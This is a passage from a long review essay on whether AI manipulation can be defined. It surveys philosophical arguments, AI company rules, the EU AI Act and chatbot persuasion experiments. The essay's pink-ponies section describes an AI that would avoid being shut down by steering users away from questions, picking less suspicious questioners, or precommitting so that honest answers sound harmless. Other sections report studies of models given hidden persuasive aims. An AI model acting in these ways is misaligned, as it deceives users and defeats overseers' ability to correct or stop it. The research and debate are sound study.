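The result also depends on how the AI combines the verdicts. If it follows the majority instead of the average, the first row is a tie, and the answer is 0 in the second row and 1 in the third. Whether this experience is manipulation seems to depend on what it is, since living with a cat for ten years is different from watching a film by a cat-food company. Whoever sets the weights would have to know that difference and account for it. The participant would also let people ignore future selves who have crazy beliefs or who became who they are through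 a clearly wrong process, and deciding which selves to ignore takes judgement too. So averaging works well against the paperclip advertisement, where almost any reasonable weights give the same answer, and poorly where reasonable weights disagree.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu present the idea as their best current guess and say that making it precise raises many complications. The AI would have to predict what people would say in futures that never happen, including futures that other AIs might have brought about, and the three aren't sure that anyone can get these predictions out of it. The participant in the discussion recalls that Lukas Finnveden thought further about the idea and came to think the sketch wouldn't be enough. The participant thinks the rule would probably give terrible results for extremely intelligent AI if people deferred only to future humans. It might still be good enough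 in practice, because people could hand over to an AI they had good reason to trust before AI became that intelligent.

The rule also depends on honest answers, because the other Tonyas reject the paperclips only when the AI tells them the truth about the world it would have made. Friedl and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no feedback-based training method that depends only on the AI's behavior can guarantee an honest AI, even with perfect feedback. An AI can learn to give the answers that people would judge to be true, which may match the honest ones during training. The theorem does not rule out methods that look inside the AI, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu also explore, or methods that usually work but carry no guarantee.

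Even with an honest AI, Tonya might not feel that she was running her own life. The participant concedes that people would feel they had less power under this rule than if the AI simply did what their actual future selves liked. Suppose that in ten years Tonya has come to love something that few of the other people she could have become would have cared for. The AI may have declined to help bring it about, because it also considered what those other Tonyas would have wanted, even though they never existed.

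## Whether a definition exists, and whether one is needed

Every definition of manipulation that philosophers and AI researchers have proposed leaves somebody a judgement to make, such as which of Tonya's possible future selves deserve a say. This may be because manipulation is complicated and nobody has yet worked out a full definition. But Steven Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that the everyday idea of manipulation rests on a mistaken picture of the human will, so there may be nothing exact to define. Other people think AI developers can manage without a definition even if one exists, because users can tell an AI what they object to.

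### A will with nothing behind it

Byrnes starts with how people make sense of other minds. We often treat our own feelings as properties of things, so we call birthdays exciting and nappies disgusting. He thinks we do the same with surprise. People and animals keep surprising us, and we come to see unpredictability as part of their nature, not a sign of how little we know about how they work. But we can often predict a result without predicting the details. When someone drinks coffee, we can't predict exactly how their hand will move, but we can predict that the cup will reach their mouth. We then say that they want the coffee, and we treat that want as needing no further explanation.

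We think of ourselves the same way. When Tonya decides to save the garden, it feels to her as if the decision began with her. According to Byrnes, this is why an explanation of our desires can feel like an intrusion. An empty stomach releases ghrelin, a hormone that makes people want food. Someone who knows this may feel slightly like a puppet when hungry, and would feel far more like one if a scientist could explain all their choices this way.

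On this picture, someone has manipulated us when the explanation of what we did stops at them. In Byrnes's example, Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. When we explain why this happened, we go past Ahmed and stop at Bob, who used him as an instrument. We assign blame in the same way, so if you trick someone into robbing a bank, you are at least partly responsible for the robbery. And if an AI never touches its off switch but talks its supervisor out of using it, we feel that the AI made the decision.

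But the chain of causes doesn't stop at any person. Bob's wish to have the button pressed has causes too, and so does every wish Ahmed has when nobody is lying to him. People can usually ignore this because they can't trace the causes very far. The better an AI can trace them, the less it needs the idea that a person's will starts the chain. Byrnes compares such an AI to someone balancing a pile of rocks, who has no notion of letting the rocks express themselves. He suspects that increasingly competent AIs will see a person as one more system "that gets pushed around by circumstance".

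The butler who knows which breakfast leads Petrov to which decision is already in this position. Byrnes expects an AI's concepts to match the world more closely as it learns, and its desires to depend on those concepts, so the butler's scruples might not last. An AI that learned not to manipulate people while it had the human picture of the will might later plan with a more accurate picture, in which "manipulate" no longer refers to anything.

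People can have a false impression without relying on it. The moon seems to follow Byrnes when he is out at night, but he could still work on lunar trajectories at NASA, because there he would rely on his physics education. Likewise, an AI would plan its dealings with people using its accurate model of them. Its concept of manipulation would belong to its false model, so it couldn't affect the plan. Byrnes sees some hope that an early AI might develop the same intuitions about free will as people have, for the same reasons, and do enough useful work before it outgrew them to end the most dangerous period.

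### Polite words for influence

Byrnes also thinks "counsel" and "manipulation" partly express approval and disapproval of the same thing. *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, for example, is not sold as a guide to manipulating people into liking you. He says people who learn to predict how others will react usually make full use of that skill and call it inspiration or charismatic leadership. This fits his account of the will, because we tend to count a desire as our own if we are happy with it and as something that came over us if we regret it.

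An AI with the same habit could have a rule against manipulation that never restrained it. Byrnes imagines an AI that wants to follow norms and avoid manipulating anybody, but also wants paperclips. It would gradually shift people's norms towards making paperclips, and would consider this helpful counsel.

But a word that expresses disapproval can still describe something. The word "murder" expresses disapproval, but a court tells murder from self-defence by finding out what happened. The difference between Irving's lie about toxic soil and his figures on street parking doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the car park. Byrnes's point is stronger when Irving has only chosen what to mention first. Irving's friends will call this good presentation and the gardeners will call it a trick, though they may agree on all the facts. Much of a superintelligence's influence could be of this kind.

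### Looking for a substitute

Our intuitions about physics are wrong in places too, but many of them correspond roughly to something in real physics. Byrnes therefore looks for a rigorous concept that could replace the everyday idea of manipulation. He calls this a "True Name", a phrase from the AI researcher John Wentworth. It has to be exact enough to hold up when a powerful AI looks for loopholes and when the AI's whole view of the world changes. Byrnes rejects the definitions based on a do-nothing baseline, the AI's aims and ideal reflection, at least for the kind of AI he works on. He also considers some ideas that start from agency.

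Abram Demski's "Vingean agency" turns the observation about coffee into a definition. Something is an agent to an observer who can predict its results but not its actions. A novice can't guess a chess grandmaster's moves but can guess who will win. Whether something is an agent then depends on how much the observer knows. This needn't make the concept unscientific. Physicists use temperature, even though an observer who tracked every particle wouldn't need it. But the definition covers only how people pursue a desire, not where they got it. If an AI brainwashed Byrnes into wanting paperclips and he then thought of a clever way to make them, he would still be a Vingean agent.

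Jacob Cannell has suggested that AI should aim to empower people. Byrnes takes him to mean that an AI would first learn what it is to keep control of its own future, including not being manipulated, and then apply this to people. Byrnes doubts that the lesson would transfer. A paperclip-making AI can easily tell whether someone has corrupted its goals, because it only has to check whether its goal is still to make paperclips. People are still working out what they want, and when they complain of manipulation, they are objecting to how that process went. Cannell replied that this was not quite his view, and that manipulating people might sometimes be the best way for an AI to empower them. He thinks any approach to alignment will face this trade-off, as parents already do. He may be right, but then empowerment can't supply the missing definition of manipulation.

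Limiting how much an AI may change the world doesn't define manipulation either, because good advice can change a life as much as manipulation can. Byrnes's "current guess" is that manipulation, empowerment, corrigibility and responsibility have no True Names, or none that would help with alignment. He is generalising from failed proposals, so a new one could still prove him wrong.

### Describing a lie without free will

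In the discussion below the essay, one participant described deception without mentioning the will. A human and an AI each have preferences. The AI tells the human falsehoods or partial truths, which predictably give the human false beliefs. The human acts on those beliefs, and the result is one the AI prefers. This could all happen even if every human choice has prior causes, so the participant concluded that the concept doesn't depend on a false picture of the will.

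Byrnes answered that a particular example may not mention free will, but that free will is "the water we're swimming in" and affects everything people associate with manipulation. He added that nobody has defined a sock mathematically, but that someone almost certainly could. His argument was meant to make readers consider that manipulation might be different in this respect. The main evidence for this difference is his survey of failed definitions.

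The argument about the will explains how people could have a concept of manipulation with nothing exact behind it, but it doesn't show that nothing exact exists. The participant's description also has gaps. It covers Irving's lie, but it doesn't clearly cover the true reports that led someone to choose the worse of two options, since those reports made the person's beliefs more accurate. The phrase "partial truths" would include those reports only if read so broadly that it also included everything an adviser says.

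Another participant defended "wanting" in a similar way. A thermostat controls for a temperature by acting to reduce the gap between the room's temperature and the one on the dial. An engineer can describe this exactly without supposing that the thermostat is a first cause. Byrnes accepts that such exact concepts exist and overlap with the everyday idea, but he sees no point in arguing about whether the everyday word "really" means the exact one. He mentions the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who defended free will in a 1984 book and wondered in a new preface in 2015 whether he should have told people to give up the term. The participant agreed that the everyday idea of wanting is a mess, but thought that corrigibility and similar concepts would still be useful once somebody had tidied them up.

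### Choices that have causes

Dennett was a compatibilist, which means he held that a choice can have causes and still be a person's own, as long as the causes are of the right kind. Tonya's character and history may have made it predictable that she would vote for the garden, but they worked through her thinking, and if she had concluded something different she would have voted differently. One participant said he acts freely when the most important explanation of what he does ends in his own psychology, not in his surroundings or someone else's scheming.

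Byrnes himself has said much the same. In earlier writing he explained that if the laws of physics predict what a person will do, they also predict that the person will think it over and then decide, so the decision is part of what causes the action. A participant called this a reinvention of compatibilism, and Byrnes replied that he had never meant to present it as original. He believes that people still make choices, but that most people's idea of choice, and their idea of manipulation along with it, doesn't fit what science has found.

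Compatibilists can therefore deny that a predictable choice involves a loss of agency. A friend who knows Tonya well may predict her vote without having influenced it. But compatibilists still need to explain which causes make a choice less her own. The participant who mentioned compatibilism suggested that B manipulates A if B gets A to act against A's wishes and in favour of B's. This definition handles the case of the button. But if Irving spends a year changing what Tonya wants, her vote for the car park will match her wishes, so the definition would not count it as manipulation. Opponents of compatibilism have long used such cases against it, and some compatibilists respond by adding conditions on how people acquired their wishes. These conditions would have to separate education from indoctrination, and religious parents and secular schools disagree about how to do that.

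Two other commenters based the distinction on the person's good. One thinks a person's will is drawn towards whatever their reason sees as good. For example, Steve buys a cello and hammers on its out-of-tune strings as he pleases, while Susan practises for years until she can play Bach. In this commenter's view, only Susan has gained power, and manipulation is whatever leads people away from seeing what is good. The other commenter thinks we evolved the concept to keep track of whose interests an act served. Persuasion is counsel if it is for your own good, even if I benefit too, and manipulation if it harms you and benefits me. Both views give clearer answers than Byrnes thinks possible. But an AI would need to know what is good for people before it could apply either view, and under the evolutionary view anything Irving did to keep Tonya away from an abusive partner would count as counsel.

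The part of the concept that best survives Byrnes's argument is about the AI's own planning and has little to do with Ahmed's will. An AI that sees no first causes in Ahmed can still know whether it chose its words for their effect on what he does, and a better model of him would not change that. Byrnes objects to a rule against choosing words this way because a good explainer has to care what people end up believing. Whether manipulation can be defined may therefore depend more on whether it can be distinguished from explanation than on free will.

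### Peace between the parts of a mind

Wentworth thinks a natural concept of not manipulating probably exists, although he can't say what it is. He begins by asking why general intelligence is possible at all. The best reason he knows is that problems break down into smaller problems. Hosting a dinner involves buying food, which involves getting to the shop, and one general ability can handle all of these. A natural design for a mind would therefore be a general problem-solver that hands each piece to another copy of itself.

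Suppose the copy responsible for shopping could do its job better by getting the copy responsible for cooking to shop too. Then no copy would be cooking. If the parts of a mind kept diverting each other like this, the mind could never carry out a complicated plan. Any general intelligence with this design must therefore have some way to stop its parts from manipulating one another. Wentworth expects strong AI to solve this problem somehow. He guesses, more speculatively, that there is one natural solution, which people may already use without understanding it. He admits that the argument is "frustratingly non-constructive".

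Byrnes replied with an example in which he has ten minutes to dry a wet sweater so that he can look nice this evening. Only the dryer's hottest setting would dry it in time, but that would ruin it. The part of his mind working on the drying doesn't delete his wish to look nice. He thinks this is because minds don't really have the separate parts Wentworth describes. In his view, attention moves around a plan as the eye moves around a large painting, while the overall purpose stays in the background and rules out ideas that conflict with it.

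Wentworth thought the example wasn't quite right. Deleting another goal wouldn't help to dry a sweater, but taking over more of the mind's attention would, and people do sometimes become so absorbed in a task that they forget why they started it. Byrnes agreed that this happens, but added that people usually notice later and learn from it.

Another participant thought that Wentworth's point still holds for a mind that does one thing at a time. When he needs to buy food, he is happy to set a reminder or tie a string around his finger, but he doesn't consider making himself vomit so that he will be hungrier later and buy more. All of these plans act on his future self without giving it any new reason to buy food. He grants that he dislikes vomiting and thinks it unhealthy, but the puzzle is how a mind focused entirely on buying food still takes such considerations into account.

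A mind may keep its parts from manipulating one another without having any concept of manipulation. One participant suggested that the part that plans a trip to the shop might get a restricted problem, in which it can choose to turn left at the lights but not to brainwash the rest of the mind. Another thought that the parts would defend themselves. If a part discovered that some strange string of words could take it over, it would fix the weakness but stay open to evidence and argument, because it needs them to get things right. After enough repairs, one part's attempts to influence another would look like normal argument. This resembles Demski's idea of legitimacy, and it suggests asking which ways of being influenced people would keep if they could block the others. But people can't repair their minds like this, so an AI would have to guess which ones they would keep.

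The argument is weakest where it moves from the parts of a mind to people. The shopping copy and the cooking copy are both working toward the same dinner, so anyone can judge an influence between them by whether the dinner turns out well. When an AI talks to Tonya, there is no agreed purpose to judge its influence by, because she is still deciding what she wants. The copies are also about equally clever, unlike Tonya and an advanced AI. Wentworth gives some reason to think that advanced AI will have a concept of leaving other minds alone, but much less reason to think it will be the concept people need.

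The main lesson Byrnes takes from the exchange is that an AI should keep its supervisor's wishes at the back of its mind, drop any idea that would bother the supervisor, and learn from its mistakes. He notes that many people already regard this as the obvious plan.

### Letting people set the standard

One participant in the discussion accepts most of Byrnes's argument but is much less worried by it. The participant agrees there is no sharp line between manipulation and help, but thinks people can judge for themselves where to draw it. If an AI reliably follows instructions, its user can tell it not to do anything the user would consider manipulation, and to report doubtful cases for the user to decide. The participant calls this a decent but not perfect solution.

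Tonya, for example, could tell her doctor's AI that she doesn't mind hearing about other patients' experiences but doesn't want it to flatter her. If the AI wasn't sure whether it could mention survival without mentioning death, it would ask her. She wouldn't need a theory of manipulation, and the AI would use all its intelligence to work out what she'd object to. Her standards could also change as she learned more. An AI that acted on its own idea of what she would come to value would have much more freedom to push her towards it.

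Reporting helps only if the AI recognises a case as doubtful. Suppose Tonya asks it to help her live longer, without mentioning religion, and it converts her to one because people in a congregation have others to look after them. The AI may regard the conversion as education, and Tonya will too once she believes.

#### An AI that also likes pink ponies

Such mistakes are more dangerous if the AI also wants something for itself. The participants discussed an AI that tries to respect its user's standards but would also like a future full of pink ponies. A critic of user-set standards expected this AI to find whatever influence led to the most ponies without seeming manipulative to the user. The critic would call this severe manipulation when looking at the conversation from outside, but would see nothing wrong as the user in it.

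Suppose there are 1,000 honest briefings about the garden that Tonya would consider fair, and that she would vote for the car park after reading any of 500 of them. If the AI picks a briefing at random, there is a 50 percent chance that she votes for the car park. If it picks one of the 500 in order to get that vote, the chance is 100 percent. Every briefing meets her standards, so checking them one at a time wouldn't reveal how the AI chose. She could tell the AI not to choose a briefing for its effect on her vote, but she would have to think of that first and then trust the AI's account of how it chose.

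The defender had two answers. The first was that if an honest AI can talk you into a future with ponies in it, you probably like that future, even if it isn't the one you like most. The second was that the AI would have to report what it was doing. It might say that it is fond of ponies and plans to describe possible futures in a way that makes ponies look attractive, and you could forbid this.

The critic said that the right response to such a report would be to turn the AI off, and that an AI clever enough to foresee this would try to keep the question from coming up. It could steer the user away from asking, or arrange for someone less suspicious to ask. It could even commit itself beforehand to a milder course of action, so that the honest answer sounded harmless. The defender thought this misdescribed the AI. He argued that an AI that really wanted to obey would use its whole intelligence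 to avoid manipulating its user, and could evade its own standards only by fooling itself.

The defender and the critic are each right about the AI they have in mind. The defender's AI wants to follow instructions more than it wants ponies. The critic's AI has two desires of similar strength and looks for plans that satisfy both. The critic doesn't think the second kind is far-fetched, because developers train AI systems by rewarding responses that people approve of, and such systems may come to want the approval itself.

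#### Standards that move

Even if an AI always obeys people's current standards, it may be able to change them. This is the danger that most concerns Byrnes in his own work. He has been exploring AI with two kinds of motivation, both modelled loosely on human ones. The first makes the AI want people to feel more pleasure and less pain. On its own, this could lead the AI to strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, so Byrnes would add a second, something like the pride people take in respecting each other's wishes and following social norms. He worries that the first motivation would eventually outweigh the second, with the AI following every norm in force at the time while the norms gradually shifted towards accepting the heroin drips.

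Suppose Tonya accepts any pressure that is at most 5 percent stronger than what she is used to. After 15 increases of 5 percent, the pressure is about 2.1 times what it was at the start, although she has approved every step. Comparing each step with her original standard would catch this, but it would also hold her to that standard even if she had changed her mind for good reasons.

Byrnes isn't sure how serious the problem is. His optimistic argument is that the part of the AI that cares about norms might notice the whole pattern, see it as bad and oppose it. One participant thought it would be right to oppose it, since most people wouldn't want an AI to trick them into taking heroin. Another suggested having the AI judge the entire course of events it is planning, so that it can't excuse its influence by pointing to the approval of a culture it has shaped. But planning step by step takes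 much less computation, and an AI could still miss the drift if it planned for its other goals in detail but judged manipulation over decades in vague terms.

User-set standards also apply mainly to things users notice. One reader of the essay cited the political theorist Steven Lukes, who distinguished three ways of having power over people: getting them to do something they otherwise wouldn't do, deciding which issues come up for discussion, and shaping what they want. The reader was surprised that so much of the debate ignored control of the agenda. If an AI manages the residents' correspondence and the garden never reaches their meeting, Tonya has no conversation to apply her standards to. Her standards also don't bind Irving's AI, which follows Irving's instructions.

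#### Keeping the AI away from decisions

Some people would rather limit what the AI does. One participant pointed out that the difficult cases arise when people hand over parts of their decision-making, and proposed asking AI for tools instead, such as a manufacturing technology whose parts people can understand and test. The AI could still influence the future through what it allowed the tools to do. Byrnes considers building an AI that is excellent at engineering but very bad with people, as some humans are. He has ideas about how to do this but expects the limitation to be very hard to maintain, because a competent superintelligence would work out what it was missing.

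### What the written rules say

AI companies and legislators have had to write rules about manipulation without an agreed definition. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. Under its rules, Claude shouldn't influence people in ways that exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass their rational agency. It may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should take this as a sign that something has gone wrong.

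This combines the idea that manipulation bypasses reason with the idea that it is hidden. The part about disclosure covers more cases than the part about reason. James gave Jacques rational arguments, but he could hardly have disclosed that he hoped to inherit a fortune. The disclosure part works less well for an AI that sincerely believes it is giving counsel, like the one Byrnes imagines, because such an AI might be comfortable telling people what it was doing.

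OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company revised twice in the second half of 2026. The August changes mostly concerned teenagers, false premises and candour about what a model can do, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five values around which the company reorganised the document in October, including human agency. Facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

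The Spec's basic commitments, which OpenAI calls red lines, mention manipulation but don't define it. The October 2025 version rules out using OpenAI's models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy (OpenAI, 2025). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found these red lines unchanged a year later. They cover what people use the models for, so they would stop Irving from using one to work on the whole building, but they offer little guidance on how the model should advise Tonya.

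The new text on people's intentions is more useful for that. As Mowshowitz quotes it, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency "by substituting its own judgment". The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or to more time for thought. If someone is about to send an angry email they might regret, the model can point this out. But it may not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

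OpenAI has thus adopted part of the endorsement account. Under the Spec, a model may treat a person's likely later judgement as a reason to speak up, but not as permission to act. This rule prevents the crudest misuse of ideal reflection. It does less to limit which considerations the model raises, and that choice could decide what the user concludes. In February 2025, OpenAI described its approach as "avoiding steering users with an agenda". This wording comes closer to defining manipulation by its aim, and it would cover the choice of considerations.

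Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. OpenAI has also admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

The European Union has written a prohibition into law. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems only if they meet several conditions together:

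- The system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

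The article combines several accounts of manipulation. It treats manipulation as hidden or deceptive influence that damages a person's reasoning, and compares the result with what the person would otherwise have decided. Because the article includes the words "or the effect", a regulator doesn't always have to prove a system's objective. The Act does not define "manipulative". In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission explains that such techniques typically exploit biases or vulnerabilities, and that a system can learn them in training without anyone intending it. The Commission contrasts them with lawful persuasion, which is open about its purpose, uses accurate information and leaves people able to judge for themselves.

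Because the ban requires significant harm, it is much narrower than a rule for protecting self-government. Even if a court found it manipulative to give Tonya only the survival rate, it would probably not find significant harm, since the operation was likely to do her good. Lawmakers have reason to want this threshold, because without it they might ban much ordinary advertising. But a superintelligence could steer everyone towards comfortable and healthy lives of its own choosing without ever reaching the threshold.

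## What experiments show about AI influence on people

Companies and legislators can write rules against manipulation without defining it, but experimenters who want to measure it must first decide what counts. Some avoid the problem by measuring how far people's opinions move, whatever the cause. Others count particular tactics, such as appeals to guilt, or look for signs that people have stopped acting on their own values. An experiment can't show that its starting definition is right, but it can test the assumptions about people that rival accounts of manipulation make, for instance that hidden influence is hard to resist or that people object to manipulation when they find out about it.

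All of these experiments used ordinary chatbots, and none tested an AI far more capable than its subjects. Chatbots can produce facts faster than anyone, but they are nowhere near as good as a superintelligence would be at predicting or persuading people. If a chatbot can influence people, a superintelligence presumably could too, but a chatbot's failure is much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would also fail.

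### Does AI persuade people with facts and reasons?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with chatbots about politics. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The researchers told the model which way to try to move the participant's rating. The statements covered 707 issues. A control group did not have this conversation.

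The researchers also gave each model one of eight strategies at random. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, while those told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, more than with any other strategy, including storytelling. Two techniques that human campaigners use, recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's own experiences, did worse than the instruction just to be persuasive. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point. When people talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.

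To find out why facts worked, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more claims were more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. The number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions in the study.

However, the models' claims were often inaccurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of human professionals, rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate. But the March 2025 version of GPT-4o got only 62 percent right when instructed to use information, compared with 78 percent otherwise. The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. In these conditions the models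 made about 22 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16 percent for the whole study.

The false claims may have been a by-product of saying so much. One model persuaded people no better when the researchers told it to make things up than when they told it to use real information. This is a weak test, though, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

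It is also unclear whether this was rational persuasion. When instructed to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. Conversations lasted about nine minutes on average, which works out to roughly one claim every 20 seconds. Some participants may have weighed the evidence, and others may have taken the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. An experiment that varied the quality of the claims but kept their number fixed would help distinguish these two responses.

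If manipulation means bypassing people's reason or playing on their emotions, then the most effective kind of AI persuasion in this study mostly wasn't manipulation, and a rule against emotional tricks would not have prohibited it. It would count as manipulation under accounts based on the influencer's aim, because the models were instructed to win people over, like a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because they win elections. Since the models argued for one side, even a fully accurate conversation could have left someone worse informed about the choice as a whole.

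#### From opinions to signatures

People can change their opinions without acting on them, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had newer models ask 14,779 British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, the persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

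Facts did not have the same advantage here:

| Effect measured | Information strategy | Other strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the petition, first experiment (standardised units) | +0.20 | +0.07 |
| Signing, first experiment (percentage points) | +12 | +13 |
| Signing, second experiment (percentage points) | +16 | +20 |

Groups that reported learning more also changed their opinions more, but they did not sign more. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a strategy's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. With only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. But in the second experiment, the information strategy ranked first for changing opinions and last for getting people to sign, so the two effects probably have different causes.

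The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause, which makes it harder to say whether the AI manipulated them. Suppose Tonya already wants to save the garden, and an AI gets her to decide which evening she will write to the landlord. The AI has helped her act on her own judgement without giving her a new reason. Psychologists call this technique forming an implementation intention, and it raised signing by 21.2 points. Leading people from small commitments to larger ones sounds more like pressure, and it raised signing by 20.6 points. An account on which all non-rational influence is wrong would treat the two strategies alike. Noggle's account separates them better because it depends on whether the influence led the person into a mistake, but we can't tell that from the number of signatures.

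Signing a petition takes little effort, and these participants were paid to take a survey. They also gave only about eight pence more than the control group to the organisation behind the petition. Outside a survey, fewer people might finish the conversation.

#### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which some people used an ordinary chatbot. Others used one secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. After eight weeks, the secret persuasion had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Some users of the ordinary chatbot had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

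Suppose that opinions before a vote follow a bell curve centred on the line between support and opposition. Shifting everyone's opinion by 0.034 standard deviations in the same direction would move about 1.4 percent of people from one side to the other, and a shift of 0.36 would move about 14 percent. Even the smaller shift could decide a close referendum if a company applied it to all its users.

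The comparison probably makes open persuasion look somewhat stronger than it is, because the survey measured its effect soon afterwards and the secret chatbot had to wait for suitable moments. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who would protect people's self-government mainly by forbidding hidden influence. The secret chatbot fits the definition of manipulation as hidden influence very well, but a rule based on that definition would still allow open persuasion, which had the larger effect.

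### Can people tell when an AI is manipulating them, and do they object?

Studies that measure only persuasion can't show whether manipulative tactics caused it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, measured the tactics and the persuasion separately. It defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. It cites Noggle, Klenk and Susser in support, although those philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative.

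They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investment and dietary supplements. Some participants read cards with one-sided arguments. Others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one option. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics with some of these participants. With the rest, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. Afterwards participants could back their opinion with action, for instance by signing a petition or investing part of their bonus. (The charities, funds and supplements were all fictitious.)

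An AI judge searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, peer pressure and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of the model's replies when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when it didn't. So the model sometimes used these tactics without anyone asking it to. But using them more than three times as often did not make it significantly more effective on policy, and the other topics gave mixed results:

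| Topic | AI compared with one-sided cards | Instructions to manipulate compared with only a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | AI did better on three of four measures | No significant difference |
| Investment | AI did better on three of four measures | Better only at strengthening opinions people already leaned towards |
| Supplements | AI did better only when it had instructions to manipulate, and only at reversing opinions | Better at reversing opinions |

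For supplements, the AI with only a hidden goal did worse than the cards at strengthening people's opinions. Participants found the model more repetitive and less helpful on this topic, and the cards, which were presented as reviews from a focus group, may have been unusually convincing. Results in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a developer can't assume that results from one country will apply elsewhere.

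People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other people or made the user doubt their surroundings. Akbulut and colleagues did not randomly assign individual tactics, so the reason for these differences is unclear. Appeals to guilt may put people off, or the model may use guilt when somebody is already resisting.

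These results are evidence against using a list of forbidden tactics to measure how much an AI influences people. They don't show that the tactics are harmless. On this definition, manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, much as a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it. The EU's prohibition requires both a manipulative technique and a material effect on behaviour, so a regulator would need separate evidence of each.

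#### What a detector misses

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found a similar gap when they used AI to detect manipulation. Their study, PUPPET, defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's beliefs, desires or emotions. In it, 1,035 people in Britain and the United States asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. In most conditions the model had a hidden aim, which was either harmful, such as making the user more dependent on AI, or good for the user. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after, and their ratings moved up or down by about 16 points on average.

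The researchers then had GPT-4o score the conversations with four existing methods of detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Scores for deception and manipulative tactics barely correlated with how much people's beliefs changed. A general rating of persuasiveness correlated best, but only at 0.14, where 1 would be perfect. A monitor that looks for manipulative language could therefore miss the conversations that influence people most.

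Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict the change directly. Four models each read the finished conversation and the person's first rating, then predicted the second rating. Correlations between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. Telling the models about the person's demographics and personality made no consistent difference. GPT-4o, the most accurate, had a typical error of 20 points. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so guessing the average change for everybody would have been only slightly less accurate.

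Even with the full conversation, the models couldn't estimate very accurately how it had affected someone, which suggests they are far from the butler who knows which breakfast will lead Petrov to which decision. But the four models date from 2024 and 2025, and nobody had trained them for the task. The study also measured beliefs only immediately after the conversation, and many of the statements, such as one about whether AI can provide emotional support, were open to interpretation.

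#### Telling people about the hidden aim

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people find out what an AI is doing. In the experiment, 488 Americans asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards risky investments. Starting after the AI's third reply, about half the participants saw warnings that named its tactics and explained what it might be trying to achieve.

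People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the AI's hidden aim without warnings, and 3.3 points with them. On a scale from 1 to 7, people without warnings rated the AI's good intentions at 5.0 on average, compared with 3.5 among those who saw warnings. Most people apparently didn't notice this aim unaided, but objected when they knew about it. When the researchers revealed it at the end, people who had seen no warnings also lowered their opinion of the advice.

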